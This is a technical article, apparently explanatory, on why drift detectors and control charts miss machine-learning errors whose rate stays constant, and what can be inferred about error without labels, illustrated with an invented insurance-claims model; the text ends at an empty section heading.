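# Monitoring deployed AI models for errors that stay constant

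## Stable errors, repeated errors and the alerts that look for change

Monitoring a machine learning model means collecting data from it once it is in use and checking that it still works as it should. Software does most of the routine checking by computing a statistic of the model's inputs, outputs or running times and alerting an engineer when that statistic moves too far. This works well for faults that appear as a change, such as a broken data feed or a sudden doubling of mistakes, but badly for a model that has made the same share of mistakes since its first day in use, because there is no change to detect.

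In an invented example, an insurer uses a model to sort 500 claims a week into "pay" and "refuse". The model gets 12% of them wrong every week, or 60 claims, but its users can accept at most 4%, or 20 claims. Over a year that makes 3,120 wrong decisions, when the users could accept only 1,040. Yet the chart of weekly errors is nearly flat, with the count varying by chance a few claims either side of 60.

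The 12% is a *stable error rate*, a share of wrong outputs that stays about the same from one period to the next. The 4% is a *tolerance*, a limit set by how much error is acceptable in this use rather than by the system's own history. Many monitors instead compare the present with a *baseline*, the past level, which here is also 12%. This week's error rate matches the baseline but exceeds the tolerance by eight percentage points.

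### Accuracy, precision, bias and variance

Measurement science has long distinguished between being precise and being right on average, and the distinction applies here. Suppose a man who weighs 70 kg steps four times onto each of two bathroom scales. The first reads 72 kg every time, so it is precise but wrong. The second reads 68, 72, 68 and 72 kg, which averages to his correct weight even though the individual readings are imprecise.

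The official vocabulary comes from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The JCGM's *measurement precision* entry defines precision as close agreement among repeated measurements, and warns that people sometimes use the word, mistakenly, to mean accuracy. The part of an error that stays constant from one repeat to the next, or varies predictably, JCGM calls systematic error, and its causes may be unknown. Random error, for JCGM, is the part that varies unpredictably. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divides things up slightly differently: in ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), accuracy covers both precision and "trueness", which is how close the long-run average comes to the true value. (Machine learning has its own uses for both words. A classifier's accuracy is the share of its outputs that are right,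 and its precision is the share of its "refuse" decisions, for example, that are right.)

The owner can discover the second scale's scatter by stepping onto it again, but can discover the first scale's error only by weighing something whose weight is known. ISO calls the known value an accepted reference value, and in practice it is used in place of the true value. It can come from theory, a certifying body or agreed experiments. If none of these is available, it can be the mean of a specified set of measurements, but then any error common to all the measurements becomes part of the reference and can't be detected by comparison with it.

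Statisticians put numbers on the two parts and call them *bias* and *variance*:

$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

The first scale has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its average squared error is 4. The second has no bias and a variance of 4, so its average squared error is also 4. (The full formula has a third term for noise in the truth itself, which is zero here.)

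How a model's error splits into bias and variance depends on what is repeated. The textbook approach is usually to imagine training the model many times, with different data or random seeds. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps one trained model fixed and puts the same question to it at least 30 times. The second sense is the useful one for monitoring, because a quirk from one unlucky training run counts as variance in the textbook sense, but the people who use that trained copy encounter it every day.

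Decisions such as "pay" and "refuse" have no squared distance, so Hägele and colleagues also give a version for right-or-wrong outcomes. The bias on a question is 1 if the model's most common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The variance is the chance that a single run departs from the most common answer. For a claim that the insurer ought to refuse, ten runs might go like this:

| Ten runs | Bias | Variance | Share of runs wrong |
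|---|---|---|---|
| "pay" 10 times | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| "pay" 9 times, "refuse" once | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "pay" 3 times, "refuse" 7 times | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the middle row, the variance reduces the error because the one run that differs from the others is the correct one. Computing the variance column requires only the ten runs, while computing the bias column also requires knowing that "refuse" is the right answer.

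### Constant over time, over runs or over models

An error can stay constant in three ways that are easily confused. A *stable error rate* is constant over time. A *repeated error* is constant over runs, meaning that a model gives the same wrong answer each time it gets the same question. A *shared error* is constant over models, meaning that two or more different models give the same wrong answer.

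Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, use a strict test for repeated errors, which they call "self-consistent errors". They take a language model's default answer, built from the likeliest word at each step, and then draw 15 more answers with some randomness. If the default answer is wrong and all 16 mean the same thing, the error is self-consistent. If even one of the 15 differs in meaning, they class the error as "inconsistent". A wrong default answer that comes up in 95% of random draws would appear in all 15 a little less than half the time, so some errors classed as "inconsistent" are very nearly constant.

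A stable error rate doesn't always mean that the model is repeating the same errors. The insurer's 12% could come from 60 claims that the model gets wrong on every run, or from 200 claims that each have a 30% chance of going wrong on each run, which also makes 60 errors on average. The weekly chart would look much the same in both cases, but the remedies would be very different. Suppose the insurer ran every claim 15 times and took the majority answer. In the first case, there would still be 60 errors, because the model gets those claims wrong every time. In the second, if the runs were independent, the errors would fall to about 10, or 2% of all claims, which is within the tolerance.

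The two scenarios would also affect claimants differently. If the same 500 people claimed every week, 60 of them would get a wrong decision 52 times a year in the first scenario, while 200 of them would get one about 16 times a year in the second. In practice, most claims each week are new, so "the same cases" usually means a *slice*, a group of cases that share a feature, such as a handwritten invoice.

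Repeated errors need not produce a stable error rate. Suppose the model misreads every handwritten invoice, and 60 of the 500 claims in a normal week include one. If a flood raises that number to 150 out of 500, the error rate jumps from 12% to 30%, although the model treats each invoice the same way as before.

A model can consistently make a mistake that another model does not reproduce. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error. This result covers only one pair of models, and Llama3.1-70B was not necessarily right on the other 90.4% of questions. It may have been wrong in some other way, or wrong only some of the time.

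A *plateaued error* is an error rate that has settled at a constant level after rising or falling. For example, the claims model might have got 4% wrong until the insurer changed its form in March, when the rate rose to 12% and stayed there. Or the first version might have got 30% wrong, and retraining brought that down to 20% and then to 12%, after which further retraining made no difference. In the first case, the records include a lower rate to return to and a moment when an alert could have fired. In the second, 12% is the lowest rate the system has ever reached, and every recorded change was an improvement, so there was no rise to trigger an alert.

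### Labels, and why live systems lack them

To count a decision as wrong, somebody needs the right decision to compare it with. The *label* is the answer treated as correct when an output is scored, like the known weight on the bathroom scale.

*Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020) contrasts internet advertising, where labels arrive automatically and nearly in real time, with diagnosis from medical images, where labelling even a small sample takes time and expertise, and the experts can disagree. Insurance claims are probably more like the medical case.

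Missing labels are a problem in addition to time and money. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 15 of which report this obstacle. Labels may come late or not at all, and sometimes acting on a prediction makes its label impossible to get. If a model predicts that a pump will fail and an engineer replaces it, nobody will find out whether the old pump would have failed.

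The labels that do arrive may also be unrepresentative. Suppose half of the insurer's 60 weekly errors are wrong refusals and half are wrong payments. If a third of the wrongly refused customers appeal and nobody who was wrongly paid complains, the insurer learns of only 10 errors, an apparent error rate of 2%, half the tolerance.

Wrong labels can make the measured error rate too high or too low. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, a flawless model appears to have a 5% error rate, which is already over the limit, and the true 12% rate appears to be nearly 16%. Label mistakes that match the model's own are worse because they hide errors. If the "correct" decisions come from a clerk who sees the model's suggestion first and accepts 40 of the 60 bad ones, the measured rate is exactly 4%.

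So operators often monitor statistics of the input data and of the model's predictions instead, as Klaise and colleagues describe. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 sources, leaving out large language models, and found that nearly half relied on no labels.

### What the common alerts compare

A *volatility-based alert* is any alarm that fires on change or spread, such as a spike, a drop, a shift between periods, or disagreement among samples. Most of the alerts below are volatility-based, or become so when an operator sets the limit from past behaviour.

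| Alert | What it measures | What it compares that with | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-rate spike | Share of recent outputs that are wrong | The share in an earlier period, or a fixed limit | Yes |
| Input drift | Spread of values in recent inputs | Inputs from training or from a reference period | No |
| Output drift | Mix of recent outputs | The mix in a reference period | No |
| Disagreement among samples | One answer to a question | The same model's other answers to that question | No |
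| Latency and crashes | Response times, failed requests | A service limit, or the usual level | No |

*Drift* is a change over time in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct answers. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) expresses each form of drift as a difference between old and new. Input drift is $P(X_{\text{old}}) \neq P(X_{\text{new}})$, where $X$ stands for the inputs. It occurs, for example, when there are more handwritten invoices than last year. Output drift is the same inequality for the model's predictions, as when the share of "pay" decisions falls from 70% to 55%. Concept drift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability that each answer is correct given the input. It would occur if an insurer stopped covering flood damage, so that the correct answer for flood claims changed from "pay" to "refuse".

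The usual tool is a two-sample test, which checks whether two batches of data could plausibly have come from the same source. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes engineers running these tests on inputs to find input drift and on prediction errors, which require labels, to find concept drift. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) covers five widely used detectors for incoming data, all of which need a reference distribution for comparison.

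Running performance, input drift, safety and output drift were the most common monitoring targets in the newer review by Naveed and colleagues. Concept drift, the only form of drift that concerns correct answers, was the least common, with two sources out of 94. Naveed and colleagues caution that a shift in outputs does not by itself establish that a model has got worse. Leest and colleagues, drawing on practitioners' reports, add that some failures produce no detectable shift. Failures can also be confined to one slice of the data, where an overall figure hides them.

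A monitor can measure disagreement among samples without comparing them to a past period. It asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ. Semantic entropy, which scores how widely the answers' meanings are spread, is a well-known version for language models. Such a score tracks the variance column in the table of ten runs, where the top row is wrong every time and so has a variance of zero.

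Latency and crash alerts come from ordinary software, where slow responses and failed requests are the main signs of trouble. These alerts often use fixed limits, but a wrong "pay" output takes no longer to compute than a right one. Naveed and colleagues note that a system can stay up and return technically valid responses while its quality falls.

The error-rate alert is the exception, if someone gives it the right limit. If it were set to fire above 4% and the insurer had good labels, it would fire in the claims model's first week and every week after. Klaise and colleagues observe that such thresholds take domain knowledge and are hard to set without causing false alarms. They suggest that change-point detection, which looks for moments when a series of numbers shifts, may be more robust. That may well be good advice for a model whose error rate jumps around, but the insurer would be replacing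 the only alert in the table that could fire with one more that looks for change.

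## Theory: why an alert that looks for change cannot see a constant error

Every alarm rule relies on a definition of normal. For the insurer's claims model, that could be the 12% baseline or the 4% tolerance, and the choice matters far more than the statistics built around it. For simplicity, we assume for now that the insurer has a correct label for every claim.

### The control chart

Walter Shewhart developed the control chart for factory production at Bell Labs about a century ago. An inspector plots one number per period, such as the share of faulty parts, and draws a centre line with a limit on either side. The inspector investigates any point that falls outside the limits.

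The usual version for a share of faulty items is the p-chart. SAS's *PCHART Statement*, a manual page for the SAS statistics software, puts the limits by default at

$$\bar p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{n}}$$

where $\bar p$ is the share of faulty items across all the periods on record and $n$ is the number of items in the current one. The square root is the standard error, a typical distance between a sample's share and the true share when only chance is at work.

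Suppose the insurer has half a year of weekly counts, all near 60 wrong out of 500. Then $\bar p$ is 0.12, the standard error is 1.45 percentage points and the limits are about 7.6% and 16.4%. An alarm goes off if a week has at least 82 errors or at most 38. *What are Control Charts?*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the probability of a point landing outside such limits by chance as 0.0027 for normally distributed data. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* (statistical process control) calculates that this is one false alarm in about 370 points. So the insurer can expect only about one alarm every seven years, and it will be due to chance.

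With the centre line at the tolerance of 0.04 instead of at $\bar p$, the standard error is 0.88 points and the limits are about 1.4% and 6.6%. An error rate of 12% is nine standard errors above the centre. The chart almost certainly fires in the first week (the chance that it doesn't is below one in 5,000) and in nearly every week after that.

The two charts use the same claims, labels and formula. They differ only in where the centre line comes from. SAS estimates it from the data unless the user sets an option to supply a known value, $p_0$.

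Collecting more data doesn't help the first chart. With 50,000 claims a week, its limits would tighten to 11.6% and 12.4%, but they would still be centered on 12%, which is the wrong target. The chart would also fire if somebody repaired the model, because an error rate of 4% is well below the original lower limit of 7.6%.

Factory engineers distinguish control limits, which usually come from how a process has behaved, from specification limits, which come from what the product has to do. A perfectly stable process can therefore turn out mostly unacceptable parts. NIST calls a process "in control" when the points lie between the control limits and form a random pattern, and the claims model meets that definition. NIST also advises looking for patterns inside the limits, such as 25 of the first 30 points lying above the centre line, which can expose a baseline that is slightly off. But when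 the baseline and the error rate are both 12%, the points scatter evenly on both sides of the line and show no such pattern.

A more sophisticated test for change wouldn't do any better. Statisticians design these alarms by fixing how often they may fire when nothing has changed, and nothing has changed if the error rate stays at 12%, or at 4% or 40%. An alarm with a weekly false-alarm rate of one in 370 will therefore fire about once in 370 weeks at any of these error rates. Lowering the false-alarm rate lowers the chance of an alarm on a constant error by the same amount.

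### CUSUM

A control chart judges each week on its own, so it is slow to pick up small excesses. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds them up. In the form that the documentation of JMP, another statistics program, gives for upward shifts, the running total after week $t$ is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

$z_t$ is that week's error rate minus the target, in standard errors, and $k$ is an allowance subtracted each week so that ordinary noise doesn't accumulate. The chart signals when $S_t$ exceeds a limit, $h$. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best $k$ is half the shift one wants to catch. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that a pair of CUSUMs with $k = 1/2$ and $h = 5$, one for rises and one for falls, gives a false alarm every 465 points on average.

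If the target is 12%, the claims model's $z_t$ averages zero. The allowance lowers the total by half a unit in a typical week, so the total keeps returning to zero. The pair would fire about once in nine years. If the target is 4%, the first week adds about 8.6 units, which exceeds the limit of 5.

CUSUM is more useful when the excess is small. Suppose the model got a steady 5% wrong. The p-chart centred on 4% alerts only when there are at least 34 errors in a week, and a 5% error rate produces 25 on average, so the insurer would wait about 22 weeks for an alert. The CUSUM total would grow by about 0.64 a week and cross the limit in about eight weeks.

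ISO's *Control charts* (2021) describes the method as subtracting a target or reference value from each observation and summing the differences. The choice between the two matters a great deal for a constant error, because a reference value may be only last year's average, which could already include the error.

### DDM and ADWIN

Machine learning researchers have built their own alarms for labelled cases that arrive one at a time. One of the best known is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection*. After each case $i$, the software computes the error rate so far, $p_i$, and its standard error, $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$. It also stores $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$, the values from the moment when the sum of the two was lowest. It declares drift when

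$$p_i + s_i \;\geq\; p_{\min} + 3\,s_{\min}$$

and issues a warning at two times $s_{\min}$ instead of three.

For the claims model, $p_i$ settles near 12% while $s_i$ shrinks, from 1.45 points after 500 claims to 0.20 after a year's 26,000. So the left-hand side slides from about 13.5% to about 12.2%, and tends to set new minimums rather than climb away from old ones. (A lucky streak early on can set the minimum too low and cause a false alarm later.)

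DDM's reasoning comes from learning theory. While the data come from the same source, a learning model's error rate should fall towards the lowest rate any model could reach on those inputs. A significant rise then suggests that the data have changed and the model should be retrained. This works if the model is still learning and is flexible enough for the task.

In Gama and colleagues' experiments, DDM didn't help a model that wasn't flexible enough. On one artificial dataset, where the correct labels reverse partway through, DDM cut a decision tree's final error rate from 38.0% to 14.4%. But a perceptron, which can only separate two classes with a straight line, ended at 38.4% without DDM and 38.6% with it. Probably no straight line fits those data well, since one class lies in the middle of the other, so retraining just produced another bad line.

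They also tried DDM on census data collected at a single point in time, where the relationship to be learned should be stable. It never detected drift, which they reasonably take as evidence that the method is robust to false alarms. But the rule compares the tree's error rate only with its earlier values, so the result doesn't show whether the tree was accurate.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, doesn't keep a record low. It keeps a window of recent outcomes and looks for a point that divides them into an older and a newer part with different averages. As Khan and Sadaoui (2026) describe it in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, the algorithm signals drift when the two error rates differ by more than a threshold $\epsilon$:

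$$|\mu_{\text{old}} - \mu_{\text{new}}| > \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4|W|}{\delta}}$$

$|W|$ is the number of cases in the window, $\delta$ sets how readily the alarm fires, and $m$ reflects the sizes of the two parts, with $1/m = 1/n_{\text{old}} + 1/n_{\text{new}}$. For a window of 10,000 claims cut in half, with $\delta = 0.002$, the threshold is 5.8 percentage points. At a constant 12%, the two halves usually differ by less than one point.

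*Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), a paper on choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs change, proves that a suitably strict version of ADWIN, run for $T$ steps, has a probability of at least $1 - 2/T$ of never cutting its window between two parts with the same true average. For the insurer's 26,000 claims a year, that probability is above 99.99%. This guarantee against false alarms applies equally to a constant error rate of 12% and one of 4%.

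### Comparing inputs and outputs

All the rules so far need labels. When operators don't have labels, they use input and output drift alerts, which compare an old distribution with a new one.

Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) for this. It sorts cases into $B$ bins and computes

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{B} (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of old cases in bin $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of new ones. Suppose 12% of claims normally include a handwritten invoice, and a flood raises that to 30%. The PSI is then 0.21, a moderate shift by the common rule of thumb, which treats anything under 0.1 as small and anything over 0.25 as large. In an ordinary week it is close to zero. It is close to zero whether the model reads all the handwritten invoices correctly or misreads every one, because the formula contains no correct answers.

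The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. It takes the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x)\right|$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of values at or below $x$. For claim amounts, $D = 0.1$ would mean that at some amount the two curves are ten percentage points apart.

Labels don't help a detector find a constant error if it still compares old cases with new ones. Khan and Sadaoui describe KSWIN, a detector that applies the KS test to two windows of prediction errors, with a threshold of $\sqrt{-\ln(\alpha)/n}$ for windows of $n$ cases and a significance level $\alpha$. When each outcome is simply right or wrong, the KS statistic $D$ is the difference between the two error rates. At $\alpha = 0.01$ and 500 claims per window, the threshold is 9.6 points, so the detector would usually miss even a jump from 4% to 12% until the windows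 grew to about 720 claims. A constant error rate of 12% produces no difference between the windows, apart from chance, at any window size.

*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitoring service that lets the user set a limit on how far apart two distributions may be. Its test is called KS but measures the largest gap between matching bars of two histograms. The limit is a tolerance for change, so a model with steady inputs stays within it however many claims it gets wrong.

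Comparing a model's outputs with the ideal, rather than with its past outputs, can also miss a constant error. If the claims model wrongly pays 30 claims and wrongly refuses 30 each week, its share of "pay" decisions is the same as a perfect model's.

### Baselines that move

So far the baseline has stayed put. An operator can instead recompute it every day, for example as the average error rate over the last 30 days. This prevents false alarms when error rates vary with the season, but it also turns any lasting rise in error into the new normal. Suppose the claims model's error rate jumps from 4% to 12% and stays there. Leaving chance variation aside:

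| Days at 12% | 30-day average | Gap between today's rate and the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 7.7 points |
| 10 | 6.7% | 5.3 points |
| 20 | 9.3% | 2.7 points |
| 30 | 12.0% | 0 |

An alert that fires when the gap exceeds three points would fire for 18 days and then stop, even though nobody had fixed anything, so an engineer returning from three weeks' leave would see no active alert.

A slow rise in the error rate may never set off the alert. If the rate climbs by 0.02 percentage points a day, it takes 400 days to go from 4% to 12%. The 30-day average is always about two weeks behind, so the current rate is only about 0.3 points above it. With about 70 claims a day, chance alone typically moves the daily rate by two to four points, which hides a gap that small.

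A frozen baseline is much better at catching a rising error rate. On a weekly p-chart fixed at the original 4%, the rate would pass the upper limit of 6.6% after about 130 days. A CUSUM with the same target would probably signal after about 11 weeks, when the rate was still near 5.5%. But freezing the baseline helps only if the error rate was acceptable when the baseline was set. Nigenda and colleagues explain that a "baselining job" sets the thresholds for model-quality alerts in Amazon's service. If the model was already wrong 12% of the time during that job, the thresholds would treat 12% as normal, as in the insurer's first chart.

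ADWIN moves its baseline in one step. After 10,000 claims at a 4% error rate, it would need about 1,500 more at 12%, or three weeks' worth, to detect the jump. It then discards the older part of the window, as *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift in Data* (2023) describes, leaving only outcomes from the 12% period. The insurer therefore gets one alarm and has no reason to expect another if nobody acts on it or if retraining leaves the error rate unchanged.

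### Changes that cancel out

An overall error rate can also stay constant while the errors move from one group of customers to another. Suppose 400 of the insurer's weekly claims have typed invoices and 100 have handwritten ones, and the model gets 12% of each wrong. An update then reduces the error rate on typed invoices to 8% and raises it on handwritten ones to 28%. The model made 48 errors on typed invoices and 12 on handwritten ones before the update, and makes 32 and 28 after it, so the weekly total is still 60. No alarm that monitors only the total can detect this shift, whatever method it uses, even though customers with handwritten invoices now get more than twice as many wrong decisions.

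The overall error rate can stay the same even when the error rates of both groups rise. If those new rates of 8% and 28% rise to 10% and 32% while the number of handwritten invoices falls from 100 to 45, the overall rate is still 12%, because more of the claims are now of the easier kind.

Separate charts would help in both cases. In the first, a chart for the 100 handwritten claims, centred on the old 12%, has an upper limit of about 21.7%, so the jump to 28% would usually trigger an alarm in the first week. But more charts produce more false alarms. If 50 independent charts each give one false alarm in 370 weeks, together they give one about every seven weeks. A chart for a single group also has the same weakness as a chart for the total. If the model had always misjudged 28% of handwritten claims, a centre line estimated from past data would be at 28%.

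### What change detection does well

Many real faults begin with a change, and few methods detect those better than the ones above. If the claims model had been running at 4% and jumped to 12%, a chart centred on 4% would almost certainly have raised an alert within a week, without anyone having to agree on a tolerance. Nigenda and colleagues describe a lender that made the age field on its loan application optional. Their monitor flagged the missing values without any data on which applicants would repay. It would likewise flag a feed that switched from feet to inches.

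Detecting change also takes little computation. Khan and Sadaoui note that the exponentially weighted moving average, a detector that gives recent errors more weight than old ones, needs only a fixed amount of computation per case. Nigenda and colleagues found that capturing a model's inputs and outputs for monitoring changed processor and memory use by under 1%. That figure is plausible, though it is Amazon's measurement of its own product and covers only the data collection, not the later analysis.

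Detecting a change can also help improve the model. Gama and colleagues tested DDM on Australian electricity prices, using a decision tree to predict whether the price would rise or fall. On the last day of data, a tree trained on all earlier data was wrong 18.7% of the time, and one trained only on the preceding year was wrong 12.5% of the time. Training on a more recent stretch of data chosen by DDM reduced the error to 10.4%, the same as the best of 134 training periods that the researchers had picked with hindsight. However, DDM's alarm does not indicate whether a 10.4% error rate is acceptable.

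### When a control chart does catch a constant error

A control chart or CUSUM catches a constant error when its target comes from outside the system's own record and the error exceeds that target by enough to stand out from the noise. The software can't check where the target came from. If somebody enters last year's average in SAS's $p_0$ option, the chart will look just like one centred on a real tolerance.

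How large an excess is enough depends on the rule and on the number of labels. With 500 labelled claims a week and a target of 4%, the CUSUM above builds towards an alarm at any constant rate over about 4.4%, although just above that level it could take a long time. The p-chart fires in about half of all weeks when the error rate is at its upper limit of 6.6%, and less often below that. With only 50 labels a week, the p-chart's upper limit rises to 12.3%. The claims model would then set it off in about two weeks out of five, which is still far better than once in seven years. (Sequential tests on labelled data use an outside limit in much the same way.)

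Nigenda and colleagues ran an experiment that isolates the effect of the target. They used census data, apparently the same dataset on which DDM never fired, in which the share of favourable labels differed between two groups by about 20 percentage points. They kept the data the same and varied only the gap that the alarm would accept. With a limit of about 22 points, the alarm rarely fired. With a limit of 11 points, or of zero, it fired almost every time once it had about 2,000 records. A gap between groups isn't an error rate, but the same reasoning applies to error rates.

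An alarm of this kind keeps firing until somebody improves the model or accepts more error. The repeated alarms will annoy the people who receive them, and the easy way to stop them is to move the centre line up to 12%. After that, the insurer can expect an alarm about once in seven years.

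## Theory: what can be known about error without correct answers

The alarms that catch a constant error need correct labels, which the insurer has so far had for every claim. Most operators have only the inputs, the model's outputs and perhaps some labels from an earlier period. They can't determine the error rate from these data without assuming something about how the world may have changed. A confident, constant error can easily violate the usual assumptions without leaving any sign in the data.

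### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the insurer checked a large batch of claims last year and found that the model got 4% of them wrong, just within the tolerance. None of the errors were on claims for storm-damaged garden sheds, which the policy covered and the model always paid. This year 40 of the 500 weekly claims are for sheds, the same share as before, and the model still pays them all. But the policy's wording has changed, and the team running the model doesn't know whether the policy still covers sheds.

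| | Correct answer for shed claims | Errors on sheds | Errors on other claims | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | "pay" | 0 | 20 | 4% |
| World B | "refuse" | 40 | 20 | 12% |

The claims, decisions, confidence scores and response times are the same in both worlds, so any statistic computed from them is the same too. The team therefore can't use these statistics to determine which world it is in. Asking the model about each shed claim 15 times doesn't help either, because it answers "pay" all 15 times in both worlds.

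Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, describe the general problem with estimating performance from inputs alone. If the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, an analyst should estimate that performance hasn't changed. But that estimate can be arbitrarily bad, because the correct answers could have changed in any way.

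### The impossibility result

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves exactly when a classifier's accuracy on new data can be determined without the correct answers. It assumes that the analyst knows the full distribution of old inputs with their correct answers, $p_s(x, y)$, and of new inputs, $p_t(x)$, which is more than any real operator knows. The analyst does not know $p_t(y \mid x)$, the probability of each correct answer given a new input. For an arbitrary classifier, the analyst can determine accuracy on the new data if and only if the known distributions, together with any assumptions about how the data changed, determine $p_t(y \mid x)$ uniquely.

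The first half of the proof is that an analyst who knows $p_t(y \mid x)$ can calculate any classifier's error rate. For the other half, suppose that two possibilities for $p_t(y \mid x)$ remain, which differ on some inputs. Garg and colleagues construct a yes/no classifier that, on each of those inputs, gives the answer less likely to be correct under the first possibility than under the second. This classifier has a higher error rate under the first, although the analyst's data are the same under both. A model that pays every shed claim is such a classifier, with World B as the first possibility.

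Anyone who knew $p_t(y \mid x)$ could also use it to build the optimal predictor, so measuring accuracy without new labels is, in general, as hard as finding that predictor.

The theorem allows accuracy to be estimated, but every estimate depends on an assumption about the change. A corollary is that no single method works for every kind of change. The theorem covers all classifiers at once, so a particular model might have the same error rate under both possibilities. If nothing has changed since a good set of labels was collected, the error rate measured on those labels is still correct.

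Old labels can also mislead if the model saw them in training, as large language models may have done with public test questions. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) shows that an evaluator with no other labels can measure the model's error from its outputs only if a fairly small number of distinct inputs make up nearly all of the traffic. A transit agency's chatbot might come close to meeting this condition, because many people ask what a monthly pass costs, and a memorised answer serves them as well as any other. Insurance claims probably don't, since hardly any two are the same.

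### Reweighting old labels

One common assumption is *covariate shift*: the mix of inputs changes, but the correct answer for each input doesn't. The analyst can then reuse the old labelled cases, giving more weight to the kinds that have become more common:

$$\text{new error rate} = \text{average over old cases of}\;\; \frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)} \times \mathbb{1}[f(x) \neq y]$$

The last factor is 1 if the model's answer $f(x)$ was wrong and 0 if it was right. The alternative is *label shift*, under which the mix of correct answers changes but the cases with a given correct answer look the same as before. The weight is then $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$, which the analyst has to infer from the new inputs.

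The choice of assumption matters even when both fit the data. For example, a much cruder claims model pays every claim with a typed invoice and refuses every claim with a handwritten one. Last year it was wrong on 30 of 400 typed claims and 30 of 100 handwritten ones, or 12% overall. This year 45% of claims are handwritten. Under covariate shift, the error rates for each type stay at 7.5% and 30%, so the new overall rate is 17.6%.

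Under label shift, the reasoning goes through the correct answers. Last year 70% of the claims that deserved refusal were handwritten, against 7.5% of those that deserved payment. To get 45% handwritten claims from those two groups, 60% of all claims must now deserve refusal. The model wrongly pays 30% of them and wrongly refuses 7.5% of the rest, which makes 21%. The inputs and outputs can't settle whether the rate is 17.6% or 21%. (Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two overlapping bell curves.)

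Chen and colleagues loosen both assumptions. In their *sparse joint shift*, the correct answers and a few features may change together, as when more customers leave a company in some states and fewer in others, while everything else relates to them as before. On real datasets with natural changes, their method cut the estimation error by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. But the method weights the old data so that its inputs resemble the new ones. If the inputs haven't changed, as with the sheds, equal weights already fit perfectly and the method estimates no change.

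### Using the model's confidence

*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, uses the old labels to choose a cut-off. The insurer's model got 4% of last year's claims wrong, so the insurer finds the confidence level that 4% of those claims fell below, say 0.7. Each week it takes the share of new claims below 0.7 as its estimate of the error rate. The model will get some claims above the cut-off wrong and some below it right, but the estimate is still accurate if these two groups remain equal in size.

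This often holds up well. When Garg and colleagues tested image classifiers on new photographs collected in much the same way as ImageNet, a standard image collection, the best version of ATC estimated accuracy to within 0.8 percentage points on average. Its estimates were off by about 7 to 18 points, depending on the dataset, when the images showed subtypes that the model had never seen in training, such as unfamiliar breeds within a known class of animal. Rival methods did even worse on these subtypes.

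*Confidence-based performance estimation* (CBPE) needs no cut-off of this kind, only probabilities that can be taken at face value. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives the formulas. If $\hat y$ is the model's probability that "pay" is correct, and the model pays when $\hat y \geq t$, then

$$\text{expected wrong payments} = \sum_{\hat y \geq t} (1 - \hat y), \qquad \text{expected wrong refusals} = \sum_{\hat y < t} \hat y$$

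Suppose the model pays 400 claims with an average $\hat y$ of 0.97 and refuses 100 with an average of 0.08. The estimate is $400 \times 0.03 = 12$ errors among the paid claims and $100 \times 0.08 = 8$ among the refused ones, or 20 errors in 500 claims (4%).

This requires *calibration*, meaning that 97% of claims with a $\hat y$ of 0.97 deserve payment. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) notes that the probabilities must be calibrated to current traffic, and that between recalibrations this is only an assumption. Calibrating on old data may not be enough. In Garg and colleagues' tests on artificially corrupted images, the model's average confidence differed from its true accuracy by 32 points, and by 13 points even after calibration on the original images. Checking calibration on current traffic requires current labels, and an operator with a representative set of them could calculate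 the error rate directly.

Reweighting, ATC and CBPE would all report 4% for the shed example, in both worlds. World B breaks each method's assumption without changing any of its data:

| Method | Assumption | What happens in World B |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, covariate shift | Each kind of claim keeps its correct answer | The answer for sheds changes from "pay" to "refuse" |
| Reweighting, label shift | Claims that deserve refusal look as they did before | They now include sheds |
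| ATC | Errors above the cut-off match correct answers below it | 40 extra errors appear above the cut-off |
| CBPE | Probabilities match current outcomes | The model gives sheds 0.97, but none deserve payment |

Some systems request labels when their own estimate becomes uncertain. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes one that requests labels for the cases that contribute most to its uncertainty, which is high where similar old cases have contradictory labels. This is a sensible way to choose cases when only a few can be labeled, but every old shed claim has the label "pay", so the system would probably never request labels for shed claims.

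### What disagreement proves

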